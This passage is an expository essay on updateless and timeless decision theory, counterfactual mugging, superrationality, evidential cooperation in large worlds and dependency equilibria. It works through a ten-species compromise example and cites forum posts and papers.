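| After the agent learns that it is heads | Refuses | Refuses |

A causal agent agrees to pay only while its commitment can still affect the scan. An evidential agent agrees for longer if, as is usually assumed, it treats its choice as evidence about the prediction. A UDT agent pays at every stage, so it never needs to bind itself in advance. According to the page, CDT and EDT can also recommend paying if the agent thinks it might be the simulation inside Omega's prediction.

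### Learning without updating

A UDT agent still responds to what it sees. In Dai's second example, an urn contains five red and five white balls. The agent watches the balls come out one at a time, and before each draw it states a probability that the next one will be red. It gets a logarithmic score, which is higher when it gave a higher probability to the color that comes out.

If the first ball is red, a Bayesian updates and answers 4/9, because four of the nine remaining balls are red. Dai's agent chooses the answer to the input "one red ball so far" that gives the best average score over all the orders in which the balls might come out. That answer affects the score only in the orders that begin with red, and the second ball is red in four ninths of those, so the agent also answers 4/9.

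The result is the same because the agent's answer to one input has no effect in runs where it receives another. Updating here removes only possibilities that the agent's choice couldn't have affected, whereas in counterfactual mugging it removes one that the choice does affect.

AlephNeil reduces UDT to choosing whatever maximises unconditional expected utility. AlephNeil also treats it as a theory for one player, who must predict the other players from their source code, as if they were machines, rather than by asking what it would be rational for them to do. Humanity would then have to predict nine alien species as machines, without ever having examined how they work.

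### Two copies and a choice of $10 or $20

Dai soon found that UDT 1.0 could fail to coordinate an agent with its own copies. LessWrong's page uses a game to illustrate the problem. An experimenter tosses a coin, shows you the result, and offers you a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what you would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. You receive the sum you chose only if the simulated copy chose the same sum.

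The two copies have different inputs, so UDT 1.0 requires a probability for the other's choice. Suppose the module returns a fixed probability r that the other copy chooses $10, whatever you choose. Then $10 has an expected value of 10r, and $20 has an expected value of 20(1 − r). The agent chooses $10 whenever

10r > 20(1 − r), that is, r > 2/3.

If r is 0.8, the two options are worth $8 and $4. Both copies choose $10, although each could have had $20.

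Greater accuracy wouldn't necessarily help. When both copies choose $10, the module's prediction of that choice is correct, partly because the agent relies on it. Raising r to 1 only makes $10 look better.

A module that accounted for the connection between the copies could do better. Let r_1 be the probability that the other copy chooses $10 if the agent chooses $10, and r_2 the probability that the other copy chooses $10 if the agent chooses $20. The agent now chooses $10 only if r_1 + 2r_2 exceeds 2. If the copies are certain to match, r_1 is 1 and r_2 is 0, so the agent chooses $20. If the connection is only partial, the agent may still choose $10, as it does when r_1 is 0.95 and r_2 is 0.6.

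### Choosing a whole policy

Dai's remedy, UDT 1.1, has the agent choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an output to every input it might receive. This game has four possible policies.

| On heads | On tails | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $20 | $20 | $20 |
| $10 | $20 | $0 |
| $20 | $10 | $0 |

The agent selects the second policy, looks at the coin and takes $20. It doesn't need r, because each policy already specifies what both copies do. In McAllister's notation, a policy f has the expected utility

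EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm follows f. The agent finds the best policy before it considers its actual input, and then returns the output that the policy gives for that input. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* had already suggested something similar. The algorithm would work out what its creator, given unlimited time, would have put in a giant table of the best output for every input, and then look up its own entry.

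UDT 1.1 still needs the module for anything the policy leaves open, such as Omega's accuracy in counterfactual mugging. It also works best when all the copies want the same thing, which the ten species do not. Suppose the species share an algorithm that takes a utility function as its input. The best policy by humanity's values is to compromise unless your utility function is f_0, which would give humanity 10 + 9 × 3 = 37. Species 3 would likewise choose a policy that exempts species 3. If every species exempts itself, they all act selfishly and each gets 19.

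Alternatively, each species' utility function could be part of its program instead of an input. Humanity's policy then covers only what humanity would do in various circumstances, so the module must still supply q_C and q_S. Choosing a policy removes uncertainty about an agent's own copies, but not about how an independent species would respond.

### Would a better module have been enough?

The game that led Dai to revise the theory is harder than the one with $10 and $20. Two copies receive the numbers 1 and 2, and each chooses A or B. They get $10 each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. Both options seem worthless if the module assumes that the copies will match, and equally good if it assumes that they will differ. Either way the options tie, and copies that break the tie in the same way will choose alike and get nothing. Under UDT 1.1, the agent can adopt the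 policy "A if I am 1, B if I am 2", so both copies get $10.

In a discussion of this game, a defender of UDT 1.0 gave a set of module outputs that would also solve it. Copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A, so each chooses the option that wins. A critic called this cheating, because someone who already knew the answer had picked the probabilities, and the same method could make an agent choose anything. The defender then showed that some general requirements ruled out every losing set of outputs. For example, the module had to be certain and correct, and its predictions had to remain correct if someone altered one copy's choice. But two winning sets remained, which differed only in swapping A and B, and the critic doubted that a real module could have grounds for certainty about either.

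The critic's objection seems right to me about certainty, though a tie-breaking rule built into every copy would serve the same purpose.

Vladimir Slepnev and Abram Demski disagreed in the comments on Slepnev's *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* about what UDT 1.1 adds. Demski thought it helps agents choose among equilibria. Slepnev thought it lets them reach equilibria they couldn't reach before. He supported this with two games in which Alice and Bob are in separate rooms, each with two buttons.

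In Slepnev's first game, Alice and Bob both win $100 if both press button 1, both win $200 if both press button 2, and otherwise get nothing. The game has two equilibria in which they press the same button, but Slepnev held that UDT 1.0 can find the better one because Alice and Bob receive the same input. Demski replied that UDT 1.0 does so only by assuming that their choices are correlated.

In the other game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the instructions may differ. Both win $500 if both obey, both win $100 if only one obeys, and they get nothing if neither obeys. Slepnev had in mind a version of UDT 1.0 in which an agent looks for proofs about what happens if every instance of it that receives the same input acts in a certain way. Such an agent can't easily prove that obeying leads to $500, because the payoff also depends on the other player, whose input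 may be different. UDT 1.1 avoids the problem because the agent reasons about one policy for both inputs.

This game is much easier with probabilities in place of proofs. If the other player obeys with probability r_1 when you obey and r_2 when you don't, obeying is worth 100 + 400r_1 and disobeying is worth 100r_2. Obeying is never worse, so even a poor module gives the right answer. Slepnev accepted that the difference between the theories might become less clear in this setting, and said the only way to find out was to formalise mathematical intuition.

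*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) treats policy selection and logical counterfactuals as two separate insights. Slepnev complained that FDT had "mystifyingly" dropped policy selection and gone back to UDT 1.0.

### Later versions

Some later work tries to replace the mathematical intuition module. According to LessWrong's *Ambient decision theory*, the variant of that name uses first-order logic, a standard system of formal proof. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Abram Demski uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it runs. The agent chooses its policy using the inductor's early probabilities. Deciding how early is difficult because the first probabilities are chaotic, but later ones may already reflect facts that the agent should ignore when choosing its policy.

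Diffractor's *UDT1.01* (2024) calculates how much computation UDT 1.1 would require. Suppose an agent makes one of two observations at each of ten steps and can respond in two ways each time. It might have to respond to about a thousand sequences of observations, so it has about 10^308 policies to choose from. No shortcut works in general, because an environment could reward one arbitrary policy and punish all the others.

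Diffractor also objects that under UDT 1.1, the agent's prior contains a huge amount of hidden information. To evaluate its policies, the agent must already have probabilities for how the world would respond to each one. An ordinary learner would get some of this information from experience, but UDT 1.1 includes it all in the description of the problem, with no account of where it comes from. For the ten species, this information would include the aliens' responses to every policy humanity might adopt. Diffractor concludes that progress requires a narrower class of environments, with some structure that an agent can learn.

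Other revisions let the probabilities change. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes an approach, dating from a 2023 post, in which agents revise some probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) is a concrete proposal of this kind. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation. If they fail to agree, it follows the policy of an agent that updates. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains over that fallback (the Nash bargaining solution).

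The agent's choice can depend on how it divides its prior into hypotheses. In counterfactual mugging, suppose heads and tails are separate hypotheses. The fallback is to refuse, which is worth $100 under each. Paying would reduce the value under heads to $0, so that hypothesis would veto it. But if a single hypothesis covers both outcomes, paying raises its expected value from $100 to $5,050, and the agent pays. Demski suggests weighting the hypotheses by their probabilities to make the division matter less, although this wouldn't remove the veto.

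Demski also notes that the method fails if two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences, because no policy can then improve the outcome under both. When the method works, the chosen policy is also the best one under some prior, but this is generally a "fair" prior that results from the bargain, so the probability weights in the final calculation are not simply the agent's beliefs.

In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski and two co-authors examine, for several versions of UDT, whether an agent would keep its desirable properties if it could modify itself. They argue that such properties rarely persist in isolation, so one has to study an agent's design as a whole.

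### Dai's doubts

By 2023, Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he regrets that FDT's supporters presented it as a clear advance. He suggests that academic philosophers might have taken more interest if they had described the whole line of thought as uncovering new problems. He lists several such problems and says that, as far as he knows, nobody has definitively solved any of them.

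One problem concerns values that refer to the agent itself, such as wanting money for this copy of me and not for another. Humans seem to have such values, but Dai's utility function is defined over the ways whole programs might run, so it can't single out "this copy". Another problem is the game in which a few CDT agents do better than the TDT agents around them. Dai also asks whether the theory should use conditional probabilities or counterfactuals, how to define either for logical facts, and whether the resulting decisions would be reasonable.

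Even a good intuition module would leave a further problem. UDT assumes that an agent has access to its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols, so that its correlation with another agent is a well-defined mathematical question. Humans lack this access, and Dai asks how they are supposed to reason about these correlations.

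## How similar must the other agent be?

TDT and UDT can both recommend compromise, but only if enough of the other species decide as humanity does, and neither theory includes a way to estimate how many do. Commenters on *Babyeater's dilemma* disagreed about whether any would. Silas Barta argued that an agent's choice settles the choices of all "sufficiently similar" agents, and that species with different values are similar enough if they are in the same position relative to one another. The ten species are, because their value figures are symmetrical. On this view, if humanity compromises, the other species will too.

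Another commenter, who had read everything available on TDT, disagreed. Two calculators agree because multiplying two numbers is a simple, explicit computation, but choosing a strategy for a civilisation is extremely complex, and a difference of a few bits might change the result. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent, so nearly the same computation would run in two places. Humanity has no reason to think the aliens have such a model of it. Also, some of the aliens may be causal decision theorists, who will be selfish whatever humanity does.

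The point about causal decision theorists shows that a symmetric position doesn't guarantee a matching choice. The point about complexity is weaker. Most of humanity's deliberation would concern its own history and institutions, which the aliens needn't share. They only need to share whatever settles the choice between compromise and selfishness, and that could be quite a short argument. But nobody in the thread gave a reason to think the argument is short, or that most aliens would find it convincing.

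The objector later conceded part of the case. Species whose preferences fit a utility function must have made themselves consistent enough to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which removes much of the complexity. If it were also common knowledge that all the species were timeless decision theorists (everyone knew it, everyone knew that everyone knew it, and so on), they would be like programs that can read each other's source code, and should cooperate. Without common knowledge, humanity has to estimate how many aliens follow timeless decision theory, what those aliens estimate about the others, and so on without end. The objector didn't know how to resolve this regress.

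The regress can change what humanity should do. Suppose there is one world of each species, and humanity gives each counterpart a 60 per cent chance of following TDT. If every timeless species were certain to do as humanity does, d would be 0.6, above the 7/18 (about 0.39) that compromise requires. But a timeless species will compromise only if it also thinks that enough others will, and its evidence may differ from humanity's. If humanity thinks that only 60 per cent of timeless species are confident enough, d falls to 0.36, and humanity should be selfish. Timeless species that foresee such doubts have less reason to compromise, which lowers d further. The regress ends if it is common knowledge that all the species start from the same estimate of 60 per cent, because each timeless species then knows that the others are doing the same calculation.

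### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave the best-known argument for cooperating with people who merely think alike. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* presents a simplified version of a game that Hofstadter ran with friends and colleagues in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without communicating. Answering C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and answering D gives $5 to the player who chose it. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by answering D, but each player gets $38 if all answer C and only $5 if all answer D. A player who cares only about money should answer C if 38d exceeds 5, which requires a dependence d above about 0.13.

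In his letter, Hofstadter also tells the players that they are all highly rational. He argued that rational people with the same information will reach the same answer, just as schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 correctly all get 39. Each player can therefore ignore outcomes in which players choose differently and compare $38 with $5. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

A causal decision theorist can agree that all rational players will give the same answer, and think that the answer is D. Oesterheld usually argues from similar ways of thinking instead of shared rationality, so his argument doesn't have to assume that the players are rational. Near-copies who differ only in a childhood memory or the font of their letter will almost certainly give the same answer. The correlation weakens when the differences affect their reasoning.

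Oesterheld adds that if you do something only for a particular reason, your choice is no evidence about agents who don't know or care about that reason. Someone who answers C on superrational grounds learns nothing from that choice about how 19 players who make fun of superrationality will answer. Likewise, if humanity compromises because it accepts an argument about dependence, its choice is evidence only about species that would take the argument seriously. Oesterheld thinks the conditions for superrationality rarely hold between people on Earth, and applies the idea to a universe with a vast number of civilisations.

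### Two kinds of dependence in a large universe

Now suppose there are n other worlds, each equally likely to be home to any of the ten species. So far, d has been the same for every counterpart. But worlds that share humanity's values may also reason more as humanity does, so let d_same be the dependence for those worlds and d_other the dependence for the rest. If humanity compromises, its expected total changes by

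−7 − 0.7n d_same + 1.8n d_other.

The first term is the loss on humanity's own world. The other two come from distant worlds that switch. They are the earlier loss of 7 times the share of worlds with humanity's values (one tenth), and the earlier gain of 2 times the share with other values (nine tenths).

| d_same | d_other | 9 other worlds | 99 other worlds | 999 other worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
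| 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.1 | +47.5 | +542.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −6.1 | +2.9 | +92.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | −7.7 | −14.9 | −86.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −6.9 | −5.9 | +4.0 |

In the last row, a dependence of one per cent is far too small among ten worlds but large enough among a thousand, which is why a large universe helps. Oesterheld makes the same point with bigger numbers. Even if 99.99 per cent of agents are uncorrelated with you, the rest may number a billion, and raising the probability that each of them cooperates by one percentage point produces ten million more cooperators.

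In the third row, however, compromise does worse as the universe grows. When n is large, the fixed loss of 7 hardly matters, and compromise is better only if 1.8 d_other exceeds 0.7 d_same, or

d_other / d_same > 7/18.

This is the same fraction as in the example with one world of each species, where 7/18 was the threshold for d itself. In both cases, there are nine worlds with other values for each world with humanity's values, and humanity loses 7 on each world that shares its values and can gain 2 on each of the others. But humanity fully controls its own world, while it has only a dependence of d_same with distant worlds that share its values. In a large universe, the absolute level of dependence therefore doesn't matter, and humanity needs to know only how much weaker its dependence is with species unlike itself than with species that share its values.

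This makes close similarity a disadvantage if only agents who already agree with you are that similar to you. Suppose humanity is certain that every world with its values will make the same choice it does, and thinks that d_other is 0.3. With 99 other worlds, compromise lowers humanity's expected utility by about 23.

*Implications of ECL*, an informal draft about this kind of cooperation, tries to estimate the ratio. The argument for helping others is almost the same whatever your values are, which suggests that your decision is about equally good evidence about everyone who considers the argument. But a decision may be especially good evidence about agents who are similar to you in many ways, and having the same values may be one of those ways. The draft's author guesses that a person's choice is at least 10 per cent as much evidence about people with different values as about people with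 the same values, and would be surprised if the argument justified giving aliens' values more than half the weight of our own. The threshold of 39 per cent lies between these figures, so they don't settle whether humanity should compromise. They are also one person's impressions, and the lower figure is for other humans.

Some species might tend to do the opposite of what humanity does. Oesterheld argues that this can't be the general pattern, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. Suppose all the agents in a group are equally likely to cooperate. Oesterheld's bound on negative correlation then implies that, averaged over the group, one agent's cooperation can't reduce the expected number of other cooperators by more than one, however large the group is. It could increase that number by almost the size of the group. Humanity could still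 be an exception, but it has no particular reason to think so.

### Treutlein's condition for gains from trade

Oesterheld's idea is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) develops a mathematical model of it. Each player is a civilisation in its own universe, and its "type" consists of its values and its opportunities. Players know their own type and assign probabilities to everyone else's. As in Giles's story, value adds up across worlds.

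Treutlein asks when a joint plan benefits a given type, compared with everyone pursuing their own values. Let G(t) be the amount that you gain when a world of type t switches to the plan, and p(t) the probability you give to another world's being of type t. With n other worlds, the plan benefits you if

G(your own type) + n Σ_t p(t) G(t) ≥ 0.

For the ten species, the left side is −7 + 1.1n, which is the formula above with both kinds of dependence set to 1. Treutlein's condition therefore tests whether humanity would gain if everyone followed the plan, but not whether humanity's own compromise makes that outcome likely enough.

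An extension of the model handles this by splitting each type into players who share an equivalent decision procedure and players who choose independently of them. You then multiply each p(t) by the probability that a player of type t is in the first group. Treutlein notes that a player may think players of its own type are more likely to be in that group than players of other types, in which case d_same is greater than d_other.

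Treutlein also shows that, in a large universe, having such doubts is equivalent to having different beliefs about how common each type is. For example, if d_same is 1 and d_other is 0.25, humanity should choose as though 31 per cent of the worlds shared its values instead of 10 per cent. It should compromise only if this adjusted share is below two ninths (about 22 per cent).

The threshold is sharp partly because Giles's compromise is all-or-nothing. In some of Treutlein's other examples, two types can each divide their resources between their own values and the other type's, with diminishing returns, so they can respond to a weaker link by giving less. The table shows how much each type gains from the best symmetric bargain, as a percentage of what it would get without one. In the right-hand column, each world has a billion units of resources.

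| Weight each type gives to the other | Value grows with the square root of resources | Value grows with the logarithm of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 9% |

In the square-root case, reducing the weight gives each type less reason to help the other and also makes it place less value on the help it receives. The gains from cooperation soon become small, though they never disappear. With logarithmic returns, the gains fall more slowly because a small share of the resources already produces much of the possible value.

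Treutlein assumes that all players start with the same probabilities for the types and that the whole framework is common knowledge. This removes the regress that troubled the commenter on Giles's post. Treutlein calls the assumption a good starting point but is unsure how far ECL breaks down without it.

### Equilibria with dependent beliefs

In a Nash equilibrium, the players' choices are independent. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium lets them be correlated, for example through a mediator who draws a combination of acts at random and tells each player which act to choose. But a player who considers disobeying treats the others' choices as fixed, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players still defect.

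Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, defines a dependency equilibrium as a joint probability distribution over all players' acts in which every act with positive probability has the highest conditional expected utility for the player who performs it. Each player therefore evaluates each of its acts using the probabilities of the others' choices conditional on that act, as in EDT.

Spohn applies this to a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein use (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). One family of equilibria has these probabilities, where x can be any number from 0 to 1.

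| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | x(1 + x)/2 | x(1 − x)/2 |
| Ann defects | x(1 − x)/2 | (1 − x)(2 − x)/2 |

Each player cooperates with probability x. If Ann cooperates, Bob does so with probability (1 + x)/2, and if she defects, he cooperates with probability x/2. The dependence (the difference between these two probabilities) is one half at every value of x, which makes the two acts equally good. Both are worth 1 + x. The players are certain to defect and get 1 each when x is 0, and certain to cooperate and get 2 each when x is 1.

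In these two extreme cases, one act has probability zero, so ordinary probabilities conditional on it are undefined. Spohn solves this by using a sequence of distributions that give every act positive probability and converge to the final one. This approach also implies that any combination of definite acts is a dependency equilibrium if it gives every player at least as much expected utility as some Nash equilibrium does.

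The ten-species example illustrates the proof. Suppose universal compromise has probability 0.999 and universal selfishness has probability 0.001. If humanity compromises, everyone else does too, and it gets 30. If it follows S_0, everyone else is selfish too, and it gets 19. As the 0.001 shrinks towards zero, these two conditional values stay the same, while the probability of universal compromise approaches 1. Spohn proved the result for two players, and Treutlein extends it to many players who are uncertain about one another's values.

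Universal selfishness is also a dependency equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is one under Spohn's definition. (*Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) mentions a stricter definition, under which not every Nash equilibrium qualifies.) Treutlein also proves that if the players treat their choices as independent throughout, only Nash equilibria remain. So the concept permits compromise for species with suitable beliefs about one another, but it takes those beliefs as given. It therefore can't be used to find d, which is part of the distribution one starts with.

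Some dependency equilibria are bad for everyone. In one of Spohn's games, Ann and Bob want to meet at a concert, but she prefers Bach and he prefers Stravinsky. Suppose they are certain to choose different concerts, and Ann chooses Bach with probability 2/3. Whichever concert Ann considers, she expects Bob to be at the other one, so both options are worth nothing to her and neither is better than the other. The same is true of Bob.

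*Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) describes a "substantial dimensional gap" between Nash and dependency equilibria, and studies a concept between them, in which a graph whose points are the players specifies which of their choices may depend on one another. For the ten species, such a graph would exclude many sets of beliefs, but someone would first have to decide which species to connect, which is the original question about similarity.

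Spohn also has to explain how the players' choices can be correlated if neither affects the other. In a working paper also called *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus argue that causal independence doesn't imply probabilistic independence, because the choices may have a common cause. The two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma may have committed crimes together for years, and their beliefs about each other may have developed together before the police separated them. Such a shared history is plausible for old accomplices, but Giles's species have never interacted. Treutlein suggests that in ECL the dependence comes from similar decision procedures and might count as logical, in which case it would need no common cause.

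### Beliefs that make themselves true

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) defines a "linking" as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach, such as "we will decide alike". He proposes testing whether a linking is self-confirming, which some are not. A linking is self-confirming if, whenever both agents believe it, they make decisions that fit it.

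Suppose two identical agents play Spohn's version of the prisoner's dilemma. If both believe that they will decide alike, each expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so both cooperate and their belief is true. If both believe that they will decide differently, each expects 0 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so both defect, contrary to their belief.

Armstrong's test therefore rules out the expectation of opposite choices but not causal decision theory. Armstrong notes that a causal agent can be seen as accepting a linking too, roughly that the other agent will maximise its own utility as if the two decisions were independent. If both agents believe this, both defect, and the belief is true. If all ten species believe "we will all make the same kind of choice", they all compromise, and if they all believe "the others will choose as if independently", they are all selfish. In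 both cases their belief is correct.

In Armstrong's own theory, agents accept a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. This favours cooperation, but Armstrong presents the theory as a way to obtain certain gains, not as the ideal theory of rational choice. It also leaves out linkings that are likely but not certain, so humanity can't use it to decide whether a dependence of 0.3 or 0.5 is reasonable.

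### Which acts count as the same?

Even an exact copy can cause difficulties. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, a forum post, compares two games in which you and a perfect copy of yourself each choose heads or tails. In the first game, you each get 1 if your choices match and nothing otherwise. You expect your copy to do whatever you do, so you choose heads and win. In the second game, you each get 1 only if your choices differ. This resembles the game that led Dai to revise UDT, except that here the copies have no numbers to tell them apart. The same reasoning now implies that you will lose whatever you choose. At best, you can each toss a coin and win half the time, and even this fails if identical copies in identical surroundings get the same result.

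Yet the games differ only in their labels. If we swap the names "heads" and "tails" for one player in the first game, we get the second. In standard game theory, this change makes no difference. But for someone who reasons from similarity, it turns certain success into certain failure, because whether "my copy does what I do" is true depends on how we label the acts as well as on the copy. The dependence d also depends on the labels, since swapping the names of a counterpart's two acts changes a dependence of 1 to −1.

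One reader replied that numbering the copies would let them coordinate, as it does in Dai's game. The post's author answered that two copies in a prisoner's dilemma then needn't make the same choice either. Another reader, who knew distributed computing, said that reaching agreement and breaking symmetry are well known to be different tasks. The author accepted that the reasoning is correct in both games, and concluded that theories like TDT will never produce as neat a game theory as people had hoped.

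The ten species have one advantage over the copies, because their payoffs single out a strategy. C is the only strategy on the list that every species values equally, so each species can identify it without sharing a language with the others, whereas nothing in the copies' payoffs distinguishes heads from tails. The species would lose this advantage if there were two such compromises. Suppose a world following either one was worth 3 to everyone if all ten worlds had chosen the same one, and 1 otherwise. Exact copies of humanity would probably pick the same one for the same arbitrary reason. But if nine alien species picked at random, the chance that all of them matched humanity would be 1 in 512, and compromising would be worth about 10, compared with 19 for S_0.

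When a compromise benefits some species more than others, the species must also agree on how to divide the gains. Treutlein suggests that the Nash bargaining solution could be a Schelling point, an option that agents who can't communicate expect one another to choose. The species would then have to reason alike about both bargaining and whether to cooperate, which makes a high value of d_other less likely.

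### What people do when they know the other's choice

Once you know what another player has chosen, your own choice is no longer evidence about it. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who predicts players' answers in the donation game almost perfectly and tells you that 18 of the other 19 will defect. If you trust the prediction, you expect the same number of other players to cooperate whatever you answer, so cooperating leaves you $5 worse off. People who cooperate because they see their choice as evidence about the other player's should therefore cooperate more often when they don't know what the other player chose.

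Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found this pattern in *Thinking through Uncertainty* (1992). Eighty Princeton undergraduates played a series of games on computers, each against a different opponent, and earned money according to their points. The series included several prisoner's dilemmas, which each student played in three versions. In one, the student chose without knowing the opponent's choice. In the second, the student first learned that the opponent had defected, and in the third, that the opponent had cooperated.

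| What the student knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The opponent had defected | 3% |
| The opponent had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the opponent's choice | 37% |

If the students had simply considered what they would do in each case, the cooperation rate when they didn't know the other's choice should have been between 3 and 16 per cent. Many of them defected when they knew the other's choice, whatever it was, but cooperated when they didn't.

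A fairly modest belief in similarity would justify this. In one of the games, both players got 75 points if they cooperated and 30 if they defected, while a lone defector got 85 and a lone cooperator 25. Under EDT, a student who cared only about points, and thought the opponent was as likely to match cooperation as defection, should cooperate if the probability of a match exceeded 57 per cent. Shafir and Tversky instead suggested that people often fail to think through the possible cases when they are uncertain, and that some act as if their choice could influence the other player's, though they don't really believe it can. They called the second tendency "quasi-magical thinking".

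We can't tell from the cooperation rates which explanation is right, and some of the students probably had other motives. The 16 per cent who cooperated knowing that the other player had cooperated can't have been relying on dependence, and may have wanted to be fair. Even if all the additional cooperators were reasoning from similarity, the experiment would only show what probabilities people use, which might be wrong. All the players were also human, and evidence that people reason alike bears mainly on d_same. In a large universe, a higher d_same makes compromise less attractive unless d_other rises as well.

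## Should the probabilities ignore what you have learned?

Most of Shafir and Tversky's students defected once they knew what the other player had done. An agent that updates on its evidence can justify this, because its own choice gives it no further evidence about a choice it already knows. A UDT agent instead keeps the probabilities it had before it learned the other player's choice. In the case of the ten species, the question is whether humanity should choose as though it hadn't yet learned which species it is.

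### The argument from commitment

The main argument for using prior probabilities starts from dynamic inconsistency. LessWrong's reference page on UDT calls an agent dynamically inconsistent if it would sometimes strictly prefer to commit early to a different choice from the one it will make when the time comes. For example, someone may value $100 in a week as much as $200 in two weeks, but much prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. A year ahead, they would commit to waiting for the larger sum, but they will take the smaller one when it is only days away. Discounting the future at a constant rate removes this conflict.

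Counterfactual mugging creates a similar conflict without impatience. Before Omega tosses the coin, paying is the better policy by $4,950 on average, but an agent that updates will refuse once it has seen heads. The agent can foresee this, so before the toss it would spend up to that amount on a device that forced it to pay. The last step of the argument is that an agent that would have bought such a commitment should act as if it had made one. A UDT agent does this by giving tails the same weight after seeing heads as before.

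The argument also applies when nobody is a superhuman predictor. In an example on LessWrong's page, Alice threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen, revenge would only add to her loss, so under standard game theory, she should let it go. Bob knows this, so he steals. Suppose Alice loses 10 units of utility from a theft and another 50 from taking revenge. If Bob always steals from people who forgive, but only one time in ten from people who take revenge, then Alice loses 10 on average if she is forgiving and 6 if she is vengeful.

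In economics, dynamic consistency is usually an argument for updating. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes it as the standard justification for Bayesian updating, because an agent whose later preferences agree with its earlier plans behaves like someone who updates. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a calculation that shows why. If a rule δ assigns an act to every observation z, its expected utility is

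EU(δ) = Σ_z P(z) E[u(δ(z)) | z].

If the payoff after an observation z depends only on the act the rule assigns to z, each observation has its own term in the expected utility, so a rule that is best overall must also be best after updating on any observation with positive probability. In counterfactual mugging, the payoff after tails depends on the act the rule assigns to heads, so the terms no longer separate, and an agent that wants to keep to its plan has to stop updating.

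### Objections to paying

Someone who has seen heads can agree that a commitment would have been useful and still refuse to pay. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls it standard lore that irrationality is sometimes an advantage. On this view, a blackmail victim would have benefited from a reputation for refusing, but should still pay once the threat has arrived. Similarly, if someone would have bought fire insurance but didn't, they don't owe the premium after a year without a fire.

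A defender of UDT can answer that Omega's insurance needs no contract. It covers exactly the people who would pay the premium afterwards, so people who refuse were never covered. This explains why you might want to be someone who pays, but it gives you no reason to pay if you care only about what happens now that the coin has landed heads.

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) makes the cost harder to accept by having Omega return every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that the agent would pay. UDT's calculation is the same each week, so the agent pays forever. After a hundred weeks it has given up $10,000 for the sake of a world it has known all along isn't real. For readers who would still pay, Demski suggests replacing the coin with a digit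 of pi, where the other result was never possible.

In a dialogue later in the post, a defender replies that UDT departs from the best choice in the actual branch only for a good reason, a larger gain elsewhere. Demski answers that the reason is good only if the prior is. Suppose your prior gave a probability of one half to your ending up in Lizard World, where the inhabitants reward anyone whose policy everywhere else is to update. Under UDT, you should then refuse Omega on Earth if the lizards' reward exceeds $4,950, even once you are certain you are on Earth. If the prior probability of Lizard World were one in a million, the reward would have to exceed about $5 billion. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broad prior includes many such possibilities. A species that reasoned from such a prior might refuse to compromise because of aliens whose existence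 it had since ruled out.

It is also unclear which moment's probabilities should count. Someone who first hears of UDT an hour after seeing heads will pay if they use yesterday's probabilities and refuse if they use their current ones. Commenters on *Towards a New Decision Theory* raised the question about a program whose creator didn't know that Omega had already tossed the coin. One suspected that if another agent had made the creator, the program should use that agent's beliefs instead, which could lead back through a series of creators.

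In Yudkowsky's example from the same discussion, a causal agent that can rewrite itself does so at 7am. It adopts TDT for any predictor that examines its code after 7am, but still takes both boxes if the predictor examined its code at 6:59. Yudkowsky thought common sense would extend the new policy to earlier examinations. CDT has no principle that would extend it, and the commitment argument doesn't provide one, because a commitment made at 7am can't affect what the predictor saw a minute earlier.

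The argument also assumes that a UDT agent would want to remain one. Demski noted in August 2024 that this was only a conjecture, and *Understanding Trust* sketched first results on it in March 2025.

### Forgetting which species you are

Dai's algorithm has its utility function written in, so a humanity that follows UDT keeps f_0. But it doesn't condition on the fact that its own world is a human one, and this matters if the ten worlds are drawn at random. Suppose that every world with human values follows humanity's policy, and let d be the dependence for the other worlds. If humanity updates on its own existence, it expects 1.9 human worlds and 8.1 alien ones, and compromise is better if

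2 × 8.1d > 7 × 1.9, that is, d > 0.82.

If it doesn't update, it expects one human world and nine alien ones, and the condition is

2 × 9d > 7 × 1, that is, d > 0.39.

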